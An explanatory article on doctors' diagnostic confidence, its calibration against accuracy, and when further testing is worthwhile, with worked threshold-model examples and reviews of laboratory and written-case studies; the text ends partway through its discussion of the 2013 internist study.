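# Clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and the decision to gather more information

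## How doctors reach a diagnosis and how their confidence is measured

Diagnosis means finding out which condition explains a patient's health problem. Doctors do it with incomplete information, and they often don't learn clearly afterwards whether they were right. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* that a patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die. Doctors do, however, have a sense at the time of how sure they are. Diagnostic confidence is a clinician's own judgement of how likely a diagnosis is to be right, usually given as a number on a scale up to 10 or 100. "Certainty" means the same thing here.

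A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis has less reason to gather more information than one who feels unsure. According to *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, overconfidence might lead to premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before checking reasonable alternatives, while underconfidence in a correct diagnosis could lead to unnecessary tests and a longer wait. In chest pain, both missed diagnoses and excess testing can harm patients. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, fewer than 10% of US emergency patients with acute chest pain have an immediately dangerous heart condition. Emergency doctors miss 2–4% of these cases, and the patients they miss die at nearly twice the rate of those they admit. But testing everyone exposes many healthy people to invasive procedures.

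### From chest pain to a diagnosis

Suppose a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two hours of pressure in the middle of his chest. The pain is the first cue. A cue is any single item of patient information, such as a symptom, an examination finding or a test result. The doctor already has a differential diagnosis in mind, which is the list of conditions that remain possible: a heart attack, in which part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood; unstable angina, in which the blood supply is reduced but the muscle survives; a clot in the lung; acid reflux; or a strained chest wall. Doctors group the first two as acute coronary syndrome.

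*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (US National Academies, 2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. Doctors gather information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. They combine the findings into a working diagnosis, which may be one condition or a list, and judge whether they have enough information. If they don't, they gather more and repeat the process.

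Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result arrives. For heart problems in patients with chest pain, it depends a good deal on where the patient seeks care. Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues (2015), in *Causes of chest pain in primary care*, reviewed studies from general practice and found that acute coronary syndrome caused only 1.5–3.6% of chest pain, while pain from the chest wall accounted for 24.5–49.8%. Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, found the syndrome in 13% of 1,151 patients at the emergency department in Lund, Sweden.

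The man's history and his ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, change the figure. At Lund, the history alone could nearly rule out the syndrome, because only 0.2% of the 415 patients whose history doctors found unsuspicious had it. A normal ECG was much weaker evidence against the syndrome, since 59% of the patients who had it showed none of the ECG changes the researchers had listed.

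Next comes a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Lowry, Doudesis and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of age on the diagnosis of myocardial infarction*, measured how well the first sample works in Scottish hospitals, and 22,380 of their patients were aged 50–74. At the rates in that age group, about 116 of 1,000 people like the man with chest pain are having a heart attack, and 93 of those 116 test positive. The test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, is 80.6%. Of the 884 who are not having a heart attack, 844 test negative and 40 test positive. The test's specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative, is 95.5%.

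So 133 people test positive and 93 of them are having a heart attack. The man's post-test probability, the chance of disease once the result is in, is 70%. Had the test come back negative, it would have been a little under 3%. The same sum has a shorter form that works for any starting point:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here about 18. The pre-test odds are 116 to 884, or 0.13. Multiplying the two gives post-test odds of 2.35, or a probability of 70%. If the pre-test probability were 2.5%, a plausible figure for a general practice, the same result would give a probability of only about 32%. The 32% is rough because likelihood ratios also vary with the setting, earlier tests, age and sex, as Hazan, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease*.

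At 70%, three in ten people with the man's result are not having a heart attack, so his doctor takes a second sample some hours later to see whether his troponin is rising or falling. Among patients of his age with repeat samples, Lowry and colleagues found that adding the change in troponin raised the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.96. The area is the chance that the test ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

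At some point the doctor stops gathering information. The National Academies committee stresses that doctors can begin treatment before they are certain of the diagnosis; the aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose the next step well. According to decision theorists, testing is the best choice when the probability of disease lies between a lower test threshold and a higher treatment threshold.

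### What counts as diagnostic confidence

In *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017) read 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined it. They proposed defining it as a clinician's subjective perception of being unable "to provide an accurate explanation of the patient's health problem". This is a sensible start, but it implies that a doctor who is completely sure and completely wrong has no diagnostic uncertainty. To identify such doctors, researchers have to compare confidence with diagnostic accuracy, meaning whether the diagnosis matches a reference answer.

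Diagnostic confidence is a doctor's confidence in whatever diagnosis they make, so it can be high when the probability of disease is low. Suppose the man's first troponin had been negative, leaving the probability of a heart attack under 3%. A doctor who then diagnosed "not a heart attack" should be about 97% confident. One study in the review by Bhise and colleagues accounted for this by asking clinicians to rate the likelihood of heart failure in a breathless patient from 0 to 100 and counting them as uncertain only between 21 and 79.

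Two doctors may both estimate a 40% chance that a patient is having a heart attack, one after a full history and an ECG, the other after a minute at the bedside. Hazan and colleagues call the 40% a first-order probability and the doctor's degree of belief in that figure a second-order probability. The second doctor has more to gain from asking another question, but a reader who sees only the 40% can't tell this.

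Tolerance of uncertainty is a lasting personal trait that researchers measure by questionnaire. In the best-known one, the Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scale, doctors rate how far they agree with 23 statements on topics such as anxiety, concern about bad outcomes and reluctance to admit mistakes to colleagues. Their answers cover treatment and prognosis as well as diagnosis, and don't measure their confidence in a particular diagnosis. A doctor who is generally anxious about uncertainty can still be 95% sure of the diagnosis for the man with chest pain.

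Some researchers measure confidence by counting words like "probably" and "maybe" in recorded consultations, but a doctor who is privately unsure may sound firm to calm a patient. Written notes can also be misleading. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, reviewed 850 admission records at a London hospital. Of the 420 that gave a single diagnosis, 74% contained no words expressing uncertainty. This doesn't establish that the doctors were sure in all those cases, since some entries merely repeated a symptom and others may reflect how British doctors learn to write notes.

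### Three ways to compare confidence with accuracy

Calibration is how closely a doctor's stated confidence matches the share of diagnoses that are correct at that level of confidence. For example, when a well-calibrated doctor rates diagnoses at 70%, the doctor gets 70% of those diagnoses right. Researchers use several shortcuts to measure calibration, and the choice of shortcut matters.

Imagine two doctors, A and B, who read the same ten written cases and give the same diagnoses, six right and four wrong. After each case, they state their confidence as a percentage.

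| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Doctor A | 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Doctor B | 100 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The simplest measure is mean confidence minus accuracy. Doctor A averages 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so the gap is zero. Doctor B is also right 60% of the time but averages 87% confidence, so is overconfident by 27 points. A mean below 60% would make either doctor underconfident. The over–under index in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* puts the same gap on a scale from −1 to +1, where Doctor B would score +0.27.

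Resolution is how much higher a doctor's confidence is on correct diagnoses than on wrong ones. Doctor A averages 60 on both, so their resolution is zero. Doctor B averages 95 when right and 75 when wrong, a difference of 20 points. Resolution can also be measured with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random correct diagnosis received higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for Doctor A and 1.0 for Doctor B.

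The last common measure is the correlation between confidence and correctness, which is 0 for Doctor A and 0.89 for Doctor B. It usually agrees with resolution, but it ignores how widely the ratings spread. If each of Doctor B's ratings moved nine-tenths of the way toward 87, resolution would fall to 2 points, too small a difference to act on, but the correlation would still be 0.89. Some researchers also calculate the correlation across doctors, which shows whether more confident doctors are more accurate but not whether an individual doctor can tell which cases are doubtful.

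Doctor A therefore scores perfectly on the first measure and very poorly on the other two, while Doctor B does the reverse. This difference affects the decision to gather more information. Suppose both doctors recheck any diagnosis in which their confidence is below 65%. Doctor A rechecks seven cases and finds three of the four errors, about as many as rechecking seven cases at random would find. Doctor B rechecks none and misses all four errors. If Doctor B's cut-off is raised to 85%, the rule catches every error and flags no correct diagnoses. Good resolution is therefore useful only to someone who knows where to set the cut-off.

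Fraundorf and colleagues describe a dispute among researchers. Some see overconfidence as doctors' main problem. Others reply that doctors rarely need to estimate how often they are right overall and mostly need to notice the particular case where they should slow down, which is closer to resolution. Fraundorf and colleagues think both matter, and the example of the two invented doctors suggests they are right.

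A zero gap between confidence and accuracy can hide errors that cancel, as when a doctor is too sure on hard cases and too hesitant on easy ones. Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate, because six right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even Doctor B's 27-point gap could therefore be largely bad luck. Studies reduce this problem by averaging over many cases and doctors, but the averages are less informative about any individual doctor.

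Researchers have not settled on a single measure of how well confidence matches accuracy. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies and found 13 that used the gap between the two, 11 that used resolution and 13 that used correlation or regression, with some using more than one. Another 24 recorded both confidence and accuracy but did not analyse how well they matched.

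### Why confidence is hard to measure

The main attraction of vignettes, which are written patient cases, is that the correct diagnosis is known, and 44 of the 77 studies in that review used them. But in one study that Aiyer and colleagues cite, nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. With real patients, the correct diagnosis is often unknown, which is the main reason 20 of the 77 studies did not report accuracy. Even when there is a reference diagnosis, it may not be independent of the doctor being studied. At Lund, the reference for patients who went straight home was the emergency doctor's own recorded diagnosis, unless they died of a heart problem or received a different diagnosis within 30 days. A doctor's confident judgment that nothing was wrong with the heart was therefore partly checked against that same doctor's diagnosis.

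Doctors also think in lists of possible diagnoses, which are hard to score. Suppose the doctor's differential for the man is heart attack 50%, strained chest wall 30% and reflux 20%, and the cause turns out to be a strained chest wall. The leading diagnosis was wrong, but the list included the correct one. If researchers give credit for any list that contains the answer, a doctor can raise their accuracy just by listing more diagnoses. Confidence may also refer to each diagnosis or to the whole list, and the two may behave differently.

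Most researchers ask doctors to rate their confidence at the final diagnosis or shortly after it, and only five of the 77 studies asked earlier. A rating given at the end can't show what made the doctor order the last test. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* covers 55 real cases in which doctors rated their confidence as they went along, on a scale up to +4 for "practically certain". First suspicions averaged 1.76 and final diagnoses 3.56, with two-thirds of the final diagnoses rated +4. Part of that rise is due to selection, because the early average includes suspicions that the doctors later rejected.

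Confidence ratings also depend on what the doctor is rating. The questionnaire in *The linguistic validation of the gut feelings questionnaire in three European languages* has separate questions for the diagnosis that seems most fitting and the one that determines management, and the per cent rating applies to the second. These can differ. In a patient with chest pain, a strained muscle may be the most likely diagnosis while a possible heart attack determines what the doctor does next. In *My confidence in the diagnosis is low*, Sloane, Matin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 physicians and found that they could be very confident in their approach to a case while quite unsure of the final diagnosis. A doctor asked only "how confident are you?" may therefore be rating either the approach or the diagnosis.

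Fraundorf and colleagues point out that a rating such as "somewhat confident" can't reveal overconfidence, because nobody has fixed how often a somewhat confident doctor should be right. In the Lund study, doctors marked 250 patients as "strong suspicion" of acute coronary syndrome, and 41% of them had it. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors overestimate. They may be right, but a 41% chance of something that can kill within hours is arguably a strong suspicion. Attaching numbers to words helps only a little. In an experiment that *Sensitivity for multimorbidity* draws on, 121 people placed "certain" at 0.96, "probable" at 0.68 and "possible" at 0.51 on average, but many doctors would surely call a heart attack "possible" at 5%. Percentages are better, although Chen and colleagues note that 90% doesn't mean the same thing to every doctor. They also suspect that having to write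 down a number would itself make doctors more careful, which would help patients but complicate research.

Some researchers have stopped using probabilities to measure confidence. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* argues that clinicians seldom think in probabilities and instead ask themselves, "Do I need to check this?" Similarly, a 2005 survey in the Bhise review measured confidence by how likely physicians thought they were to seek help with the diagnosis. This approach is probably closer to how doctors think on the ward, but it is poorly suited to testing whether confidence governs the search for information, because it defines unsure doctors as those who would look further, so the link is built into the measure.

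## When another test is worth having, and how confidence could signal it

Decision theorists can calculate when the doctor looking after the man with chest pain should stop gathering information and act, given the odds and the stakes. But doctors seldom put a formal number on the pre-test probability, as Hazan and colleagues note, let alone do the rest of the calculation. Psychologists have therefore looked for a simpler signal of when to stop, and confidence is the obvious candidate. How well it could work depends on whether doctors tend to be less confident when another test is worth having.

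### The threshold model

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out the standard theory in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test and decide based on the result. Withholding treatment is best when the probability of disease is below the test threshold, treating at once is best when it is above the treatment threshold, and testing is best in between.

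*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives both thresholds by comparing the expected gain from each action. Let p be the probability of disease, b the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and l the loss from treating a patient who doesn't. All gains and losses must be in the same unit, such as money or time in good health.

Without a test, treatment gains b with probability p and loses l with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

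p × b − (1 − p) × l

which is zero when p = l / (l + b). If treating a sick patient gains 20 units and treating a healthy one costs 5, this break-even probability is 5/25, or 20%. A doctor with no test to hand should treat anyone above it and nobody below it.

Now add a test that costs t units, counting both money and harm, and suppose the doctor treats only if the result is positive. For a patient below the break-even probability, the alternative is no treatment, which gains nothing. With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, testing gains p × Se × b, because sick patients who test positive get treated. It loses (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × l, because some healthy patients get treated too, and it costs t. Setting the total to zero and solving for p gives

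test threshold = [(1 − Sp) × l + t] / [(1 − Sp) × l + Se × b]

For a patient above the break-even probability, the alternative is to treat at once. Testing then gains (1 − p) × Sp × l, because healthy patients who test negative escape treatment. It loses p × (1 − Se) × b, because some sick patients go untreated, and again it costs t. The same step gives

treatment threshold = [Sp × l − t] / [Sp × l + (1 − Se) × b]

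Suppose the test costs 0.5 units and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The test threshold is (0.5 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 18), or 5.4%. The treatment threshold is (4.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 + 2), or 61.5%. If the test cost 3.2 units, the two thresholds would meet at 20% and testing would not be worthwhile for any patient.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considered patients who might have a deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a leg vein that can travel to the lung. By his estimates, 10% of patients with an untreated clot die in the short term, against 2% of those who take blood thinners, and bleeding caused by the drugs kills 1% of people who have no clot. Treatment therefore prevents 8 deaths per 100 patients with a clot and causes 1 per 100 patients without one, which puts the break-even probability of a clot at 1/9, or 11.1%. Venography, an X-ray of the veins, shows almost perfectly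 whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients in his example, so it is worth doing when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

Habbema's range is wide because the test is very accurate and its risk is small compared with the 8-point benefit of treatment. He also shows how much the answer depends on the estimates. If the ratio of benefit to risk is somewhere between 15:1 and 5:1, the break-even probability is somewhere between about 6% and 17%.

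### Why low confidence and a worthwhile test can come apart

The value of information is how much a doctor can expect a further finding to improve the decision, minus the finding's cost and harm. Böttcher and Felder keep the cost separate and call the net figure the incremental net benefit. The table shows the value of information at six probabilities of disease, using the numbers from the worked example. Gains are relative to withholding treatment, and the figures for testing assume that the doctor acts on the result.

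| Probability of disease | What the doctor believes | Gain from treating at once | Gain from testing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% sure disease is absent | −4.50 | −0.63 | Withhold treatment |
| 10% | 90% sure disease is absent | −2.50 | 0.85 | Test |
| 20% | 80% sure disease is absent | 0.00 | 2.70 | Test |
| 50% | Could be either | 7.50 | 8.25 | Test |
| 70% | 70% sure disease is present | 12.50 | 11.95 | Treat |
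| 90% | 90% sure disease is present | 17.50 | 15.65 | Treat |

A doctor who is 90% sure that the disease is absent should test, while a less confident doctor, who is only 70% sure that it is present, should treat without testing. A doctor who is 90% sure that it is present should also treat without testing, so two equally confident doctors may need to act differently. Even total uncertainty is a poor guide, since the test adds less at a 50% probability of disease (0.75 units) than at 10% (0.85 units). It adds most at the break-even probability of 20%, where the doctor is fairly confident that the disease is absent but treating and not treating are equally good choices.

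A test helps only if its result could change what the doctor does. If the probability of disease is 70%, a negative result would lower it to about 21%, which is still above the break-even point, so the doctor would treat either way. If it is 10%, a positive result would raise it to 50%, and the doctor would treat a patient who would otherwise have gone without. Likelihood ratios give a quick way to check this, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* uses them to write the thresholds. Dividing the break-even odds, here 0.25, by the likelihood ratio of a positive result gives the lower limit, and dividing them by that of a negative result gives the upper limit. With the ratios from the chest pain example, these limits correspond to probabilities of 2.7% and 69.2%. Outside that range, no result could change the decision. The two thresholds are a little closer together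 than these limits because the test also has to cover its cost.

A test's value depends as much on how informative it is as on how unsure the doctor is. Böttcher and Felder show that the peak value, before costs, is proportional to the test's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. That figure would be zero for a test that came back positive in half of sick patients and half of healthy ones. Such a test would be worth −0.5 units to a doctor who put the chance of disease at 20%, and no more than that to any other doctor, however unsure.

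The man with chest pain had a 70% probability of a heart attack after his first troponin result, and his doctor took a second sample. Another blood sample is a small burden, whereas treating a healthy man for a heart attack can involve an invasive procedure. If needless treatment carried a loss of 20 units instead of 5, and the test a loss of 0.1, the treatment threshold would rise to 89.5%, and testing at 70% would be right. How low confidence must be to justify a test therefore depends on the disease.

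Under the threshold model, a test result has value only if it changes management, so a change in confidence can be a misleading sign of value. Hazan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of spinal fluid tests for Alzheimer's disease, in which results raised clinicians' confidence by 14% on average and changed the management of 31% of patients. Confidence changed most among the clinicians who were least confident beforehand.

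In principle, a test can be worth having for reassurance alone, since a calmer patient is a benefit and the model could include it, but in practice the benefit seems to be small. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, cite a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials in which tests for symptoms with a low risk of serious illness did very little to reduce patients' anxiety.

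The model has other limits. Pauker and Kassirer assumed that treatment works, and *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) adds the chance that it fails. Böttcher and Felder extend the calculation to sequences of tests, but they treat the results as independent once the disease status is fixed, and they acknowledge that real results may be correlated. For a study of confidence, the most important limit is that p has to be right. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of a disease that only 30% of such patients have. Testing isn't worthwhile at the doctor's estimate, but at the true probability it is worth about 2 units more than treating at once. Doctors' actual thresholds also differ from the calculated ones, as the later evidence from everyday practice shows.

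### How people might decide to stop

People cannot sense the value of information directly. The simplest psychological account is that they gather evidence until they no longer feel unsure.

This idea comes from research on quick perceptual choices. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* describes models in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two bounds, each of which commits the person to an answer. Clear evidence reaches a bound quickly, and usually the correct one. Moving the bounds further apart makes decisions slower and more accurate. Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, apply the same idea to deliberate search. They propose that each person keeps acquiring information until they reach their desired level of confidence, which would explain why some people search much longer than others.

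Suppose a doctor following such a rule starts at a 50% probability of disease and can repeat the test from the worked example, with independent results. One positive result raises the probability to 90%, a second to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%. A doctor who wants to be 80% sure would stop after one positive result, while one who wants to be 99% sure would need three. By the threshold model, the second and third tests are unnecessary, because 90% is already well above the treatment threshold.

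If the first result is negative, the probability falls to 10%. The doctor who wants to be 80% sure stops here too, being 90% sure that there is no disease. But 10% is between the two thresholds, so a second test is worth having. A confidence rule with one stopping point treats the two results alike, even though the stakes make them very different. A doctor could fix this by requiring more confidence to rule out a dangerous disease than to rule it in. That is sensible, but the stopping point then has to reflect all the benefits, losses and costs, because confidence itself reflects none of them.

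In related research on reasoning, the psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues proposed that the first answer to come to mind comes with a "feeling of rightness", a sense of how right it is. People tend to keep the answer and stop thinking if the feeling is strong, and are more likely to work through the problem analytically if it is weak. For a doctor, the answer would be the first diagnosis that occurs to them, and an easy match with a familiar pattern would end the analysis early by making that diagnosis feel right.

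In evidence accumulation models, confidence reflects the evidence gathered so far. The feeling of rightness, by contrast, can depend on how easily the answer came, which may have little to do with the evidence for it. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* builds a similar split into the threshold model by giving intuition a weight in the decision. If the doctor relies on intuition alone, testing is never worthwhile in that model, because intuition treats disease as either present or absent and a test can only change its probability.

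### A memory model of diagnostic search

Accumulation models take the list of possible answers as given, but in diagnosis the doctor has to think of them. HyGene (short for "hypothesis generation") is a computer model of how people think of possible answers. Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues developed it from 2008. Sahgal's (2025) master's thesis, *Cost Sensitivity in External Information Search and Hypothesis Testing*, which Thomas supervised, describes it step by step.

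In the model, the patient's symptoms prompt the doctor's memory. The more closely a remembered case resembles the patient, the more active it becomes. The model cubes the resemblance, so a case twice as similar counts eight times as much. The most active cases blend into a composite picture, which brings matching diagnoses to mind. Working memory can hold only a few of these, the "leading contenders". The doctor then looks for tests that would distinguish between them. If the best test seems useful enough, the doctor orders it, and the result prompts memory again. Otherwise, the search ends.

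The model sets the probability of a diagnosis by dividing its activation by the total for all the contenders, so leaving one out raises the probability of the others. In the earlier differential, a heart attack was 50% likely, a strained chest wall 30% and reflux 20%. If reflux never comes to mind, the same memories make a heart attack 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. In the worked example, that would take the doctor past the treatment threshold without a new finding. The doctor would also see no point in a test whose only use is to tell reflux from a heart attack. Starting with only a few hypotheses can therefore both raise confidence and narrow the search, and neither effect would feel like a mistake to the doctor.

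The stopping rule in HyGene is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^[g × (Δev − θ)])

Δev is how much the person expects further search to improve the value of the decision, θ is the improvement they require, and g is how sharply they respond to the difference between the two. When Δev equals θ, they are as likely to stop as to go on. With g at 1, an expected improvement 2 units above the requirement cuts the chance of stopping to 12%. This is closer to the threshold model than to a confidence rule, because confidence affects search only through the expected improvement. The errors come from calculating that improvement over too short a list.

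Sahgal tested part of this on 119 students, who learned to diagnose four invented diseases over hundreds of practice trials. The students then had to buy their test results at prices from $120 to $320 in game money, earning $1,000 for a correct diagnosis and losing $500 for a wrong one. They responded to both price and usefulness. When the presenting symptom made two tests equally informative, their preference shifted toward the cheaper one. They bought an average of 2.47 tests when the first result didn't fit the disease that the symptom suggested, and 1.90 when it did.

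Sahgal takes the extra buying as a sign that uncertainty drives search. That may be so, but Sahgal calculated the students' certainty from the odds in the game, not from their own ratings. The odds also suggest that they bought too many tests. If the four diseases were equally common, the most informative test raised the chance of a correct diagnosis from 45% to 72%, which was worth its price. After that, no other result could make a different diagnosis more likely than the leading one, so the most profitable plan was to buy one test and stop, whatever the result. The students bought about two even when the first result fitted, and more when it didn't. This looks more like trying to feel sure than calculating the value of the next test.

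### Laboratory experiments on confidence and search

To show that confidence itself affects whether people look for more information, researchers have to separate it from accuracy. People are usually less confident on hard problems, so if they do so more on those problems, the reason could be the difficulty rather than their low confidence.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung found a way around this in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018). In their task, people see eight coloured shapes and judge whether the average colour is closer to red or to blue. The researchers can make the task hard either by making all the shapes purplish, so that the average is near the boundary, or by mixing very different colours, even though the average is then clearer. With the right settings, people make about as many errors on both kinds of display, but they feel less sure about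 the mixed ones.

In the main experiment, 20 people could ask for more information before they answered. They asked more often on the jumbled displays, where their confidence was lower but their accuracy was the same. A preregistered replication with 50 people and more levels of difficulty gave the same result. This is the best evidence that confidence affects how often people seek more information, beyond the effect of difficulty. Some doubt remains because a jumbled display may also look like one that a second glance would sort out, so people may have been responding to what they expected to learn.

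*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up with the same colours. The analysis included 15 people, who saw each display for a fifth of a second and gave a quick first answer. On three-quarters of the trials, they could then give up 1 point to see an easier version of the display. They gained 5 points for a correct final answer and lost 5 for an error. On the remaining trials they had to answer without a second look, and the confidence ratings came from those trials.

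People chose to look again 43.2% of the time, though individual rates ranged from 2% to 94%. People looked again more often in conditions where they were less confident, and confidence predicted this even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, response time and the two kinds of difficulty. The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a program to tell high confidence from low. On different trials, the program could predict whether people would ask for a second look from activity about 350 to 700 milliseconds after their first answer.

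This time, however, people were equally confident about the jumbled and purplish displays. They again looked more often at the jumbled ones, and they made no more errors on them. They were also slower on the jumbled displays, so hesitation may partly explain why they looked at them more often. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* similarly reports that people sought more evidence after slow decisions and after errors. There was no clear link between how confident people were overall and how often they looked again (r = 0.22), but a sample of 15 could easily have missed a moderate one.

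In this experiment, a correct answer is worth 10 points more than an error, so giving up 1 point for another look is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Anyone already more than 90% sure can't gain that much, but a less confident person usually can, because the second display is always easier. Mistaking red for blue loses as many points as mistaking blue for red, so the value of another look doesn't depend on which answer the person favours. Low confidence is therefore a good guide to the value of information in this task, and people who follow it do well. It may be a poorer guide in diagnosis, where missing a disease and treating a healthy patient rarely do equal harm and the next test may be useless. The experiments show that people use confidence to decide when to search in a setting where it makes sense to do so.

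Other laboratory work suggests that the link between confidence and search is looser than a fixed stopping rule would imply. Wei (2021), in *Confidence and Information Seeking in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, found that people became more confident when they committed to a choice, even after accounting for their objective chance of being right. That boost had no lasting effect on how much information they sought afterwards, so some reported confidence seems to have no bearing on search. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* found that more dogmatic people searched less in a flickering-dot task where they could pay for extra evidence. More uncertainty does not always lead to more search either. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people usually explored what they knew least about but avoided it when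 they were most uncertain overall. A doctor who is very uncertain about a case might likewise fall back on what is familiar.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts make the same prediction when an unsure doctor still has a useful question to ask. Their predictions differ when a doctor is confident but wrong, or is unsure but has only useless cues left.

| Account | Confident but wrong | Unsure, with only useless cues left |
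|---|---|---|
| Threshold model, using the doctor's own probability | Stops, if the probability is outside the thresholds | Stops |
| Threshold model, using the true probability | Tests, if the true figure is between the thresholds | Stops |
| Search until a desired confidence | Stops | Keeps asking |
| Feeling of rightness | Stops, especially if the answer came easily | Thinks again, and may ask more |
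| HyGene | Stops, unless a missing diagnosis comes to mind | Stops, unless the cue seems to separate the contenders |

Nearly every account predicts that a confident but mistaken doctor will stop gathering information too soon, so finding that doctors do this would not favour one account over another. There is some evidence that people do. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, participants worked through disease scenarios after receiving no relevant knowledge, a little, or a lot. Those with a little asked for more information less often than those with none (by 15 percentage points) or a lot (by 22 points), and the other two groups behaved alike. A little knowledge seems to have made people feel that they knew enough.

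We could tell the accounts apart by seeing how such a doctor responds to different kinds of help. If doctors search until they reach a desired confidence, anything that lowers their confidence should restart the search, including a bare warning that doctors are often too sure. If HyGene is right, a warning should do little, because the doctor still has the same diagnoses in mind and no reason to value a different test. Naming a diagnosis the doctor had overlooked should work much better, and it should change which tests the doctor orders as well as how many. If search depends on the feeling of rightness, making a case harder to read might be enough to prompt a second thought, even though the facts are the same.

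The contrast is sharper when cues are useless. A person trying to reach a desired confidence will keep asking because they aren't there yet, while a person weighing the value of information will stop and act on what they have. *Confidence-driven information seeking is suboptimal in the context of fake news* comes close to testing this. In an online study, 314 US citizens judged whether headlines were true or fake and could ask for more information before deciding. Low confidence was the main reason they asked, for both kinds of headline. The extra information improved their accuracy on true headlines but left it at chance on fake ones. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on fake headlines, where moderately confident people were the least accurate.

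That result fits a confidence rule, but it doesn't rule out the value-of-information account. Participants couldn't have known beforehand that the extra information wouldn't help, so asking for it may have been reasonable. A cleaner test would use cues that people already know to be useless. In Sahgal's game, one of the four tests gave the same results whatever the disease, and the students had hundreds of practice trials to notice this. They seldom bought that test, which counts against the idea that unsure people will ask for any information. But *The demand for and avoidance of information*, with 2,361 people across five experiments, found that people wanted information more when it seemed more important, even if it couldn't help them decide anything.

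An experiment could also keep the cue useful but make one error worse than the other. Suppose missing a disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, as in the worked example, and the same test is available for two patients. The person deciding is 90% sure that the first patient doesn't have the disease and 70% sure that the second does. Someone who follows confidence will test only the second patient, while someone who follows the value of information will test only the first. The colour experiments can't show which people do, because their two errors are equally bad. The experiments in which family doctors choose which cues to ask for are closer to clinical practice, where a doctor can have strong reasons to rule out an unlikely disease.

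## Written-case studies of whether confidence follows accuracy

Doctors can use their confidence to judge when to gather more information only if they are less confident when their diagnosis is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly with written cases. The best-known studies found little relation between confidence and accuracy. Other studies, and sometimes the same ones analysed differently, found that doctors are more confident when they are right.

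### Nearly as sure of the hard cases

In 2013 the cognitive psychologist Ashley Meyer and her colleagues published an experiment in which 118 US general internists, recruited through an online community of physicians, each worked through two easier and two harder cases on a website. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, described one of each in a podcast with Meyer and her co-author Hardeep Singh. In the easier case, a 60-year-old man had three weeks of lower abdominal cramps, with weight loss, anaemia and hidden blood in his stool. In the harder one, a 68-year-old man had fever, fatigue, joint pain and shoulders that hurt when he raised his arms, but no swollen joints.

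The internists received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test result. After each stage they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they also said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, an informal discussion with a colleague, a referral or reference material.

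The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their confidence averaged 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones, a difference that HealthDay's *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) described as probably too small to matter clinically. If the ratings are treated as percentages, which is a rough conversion, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

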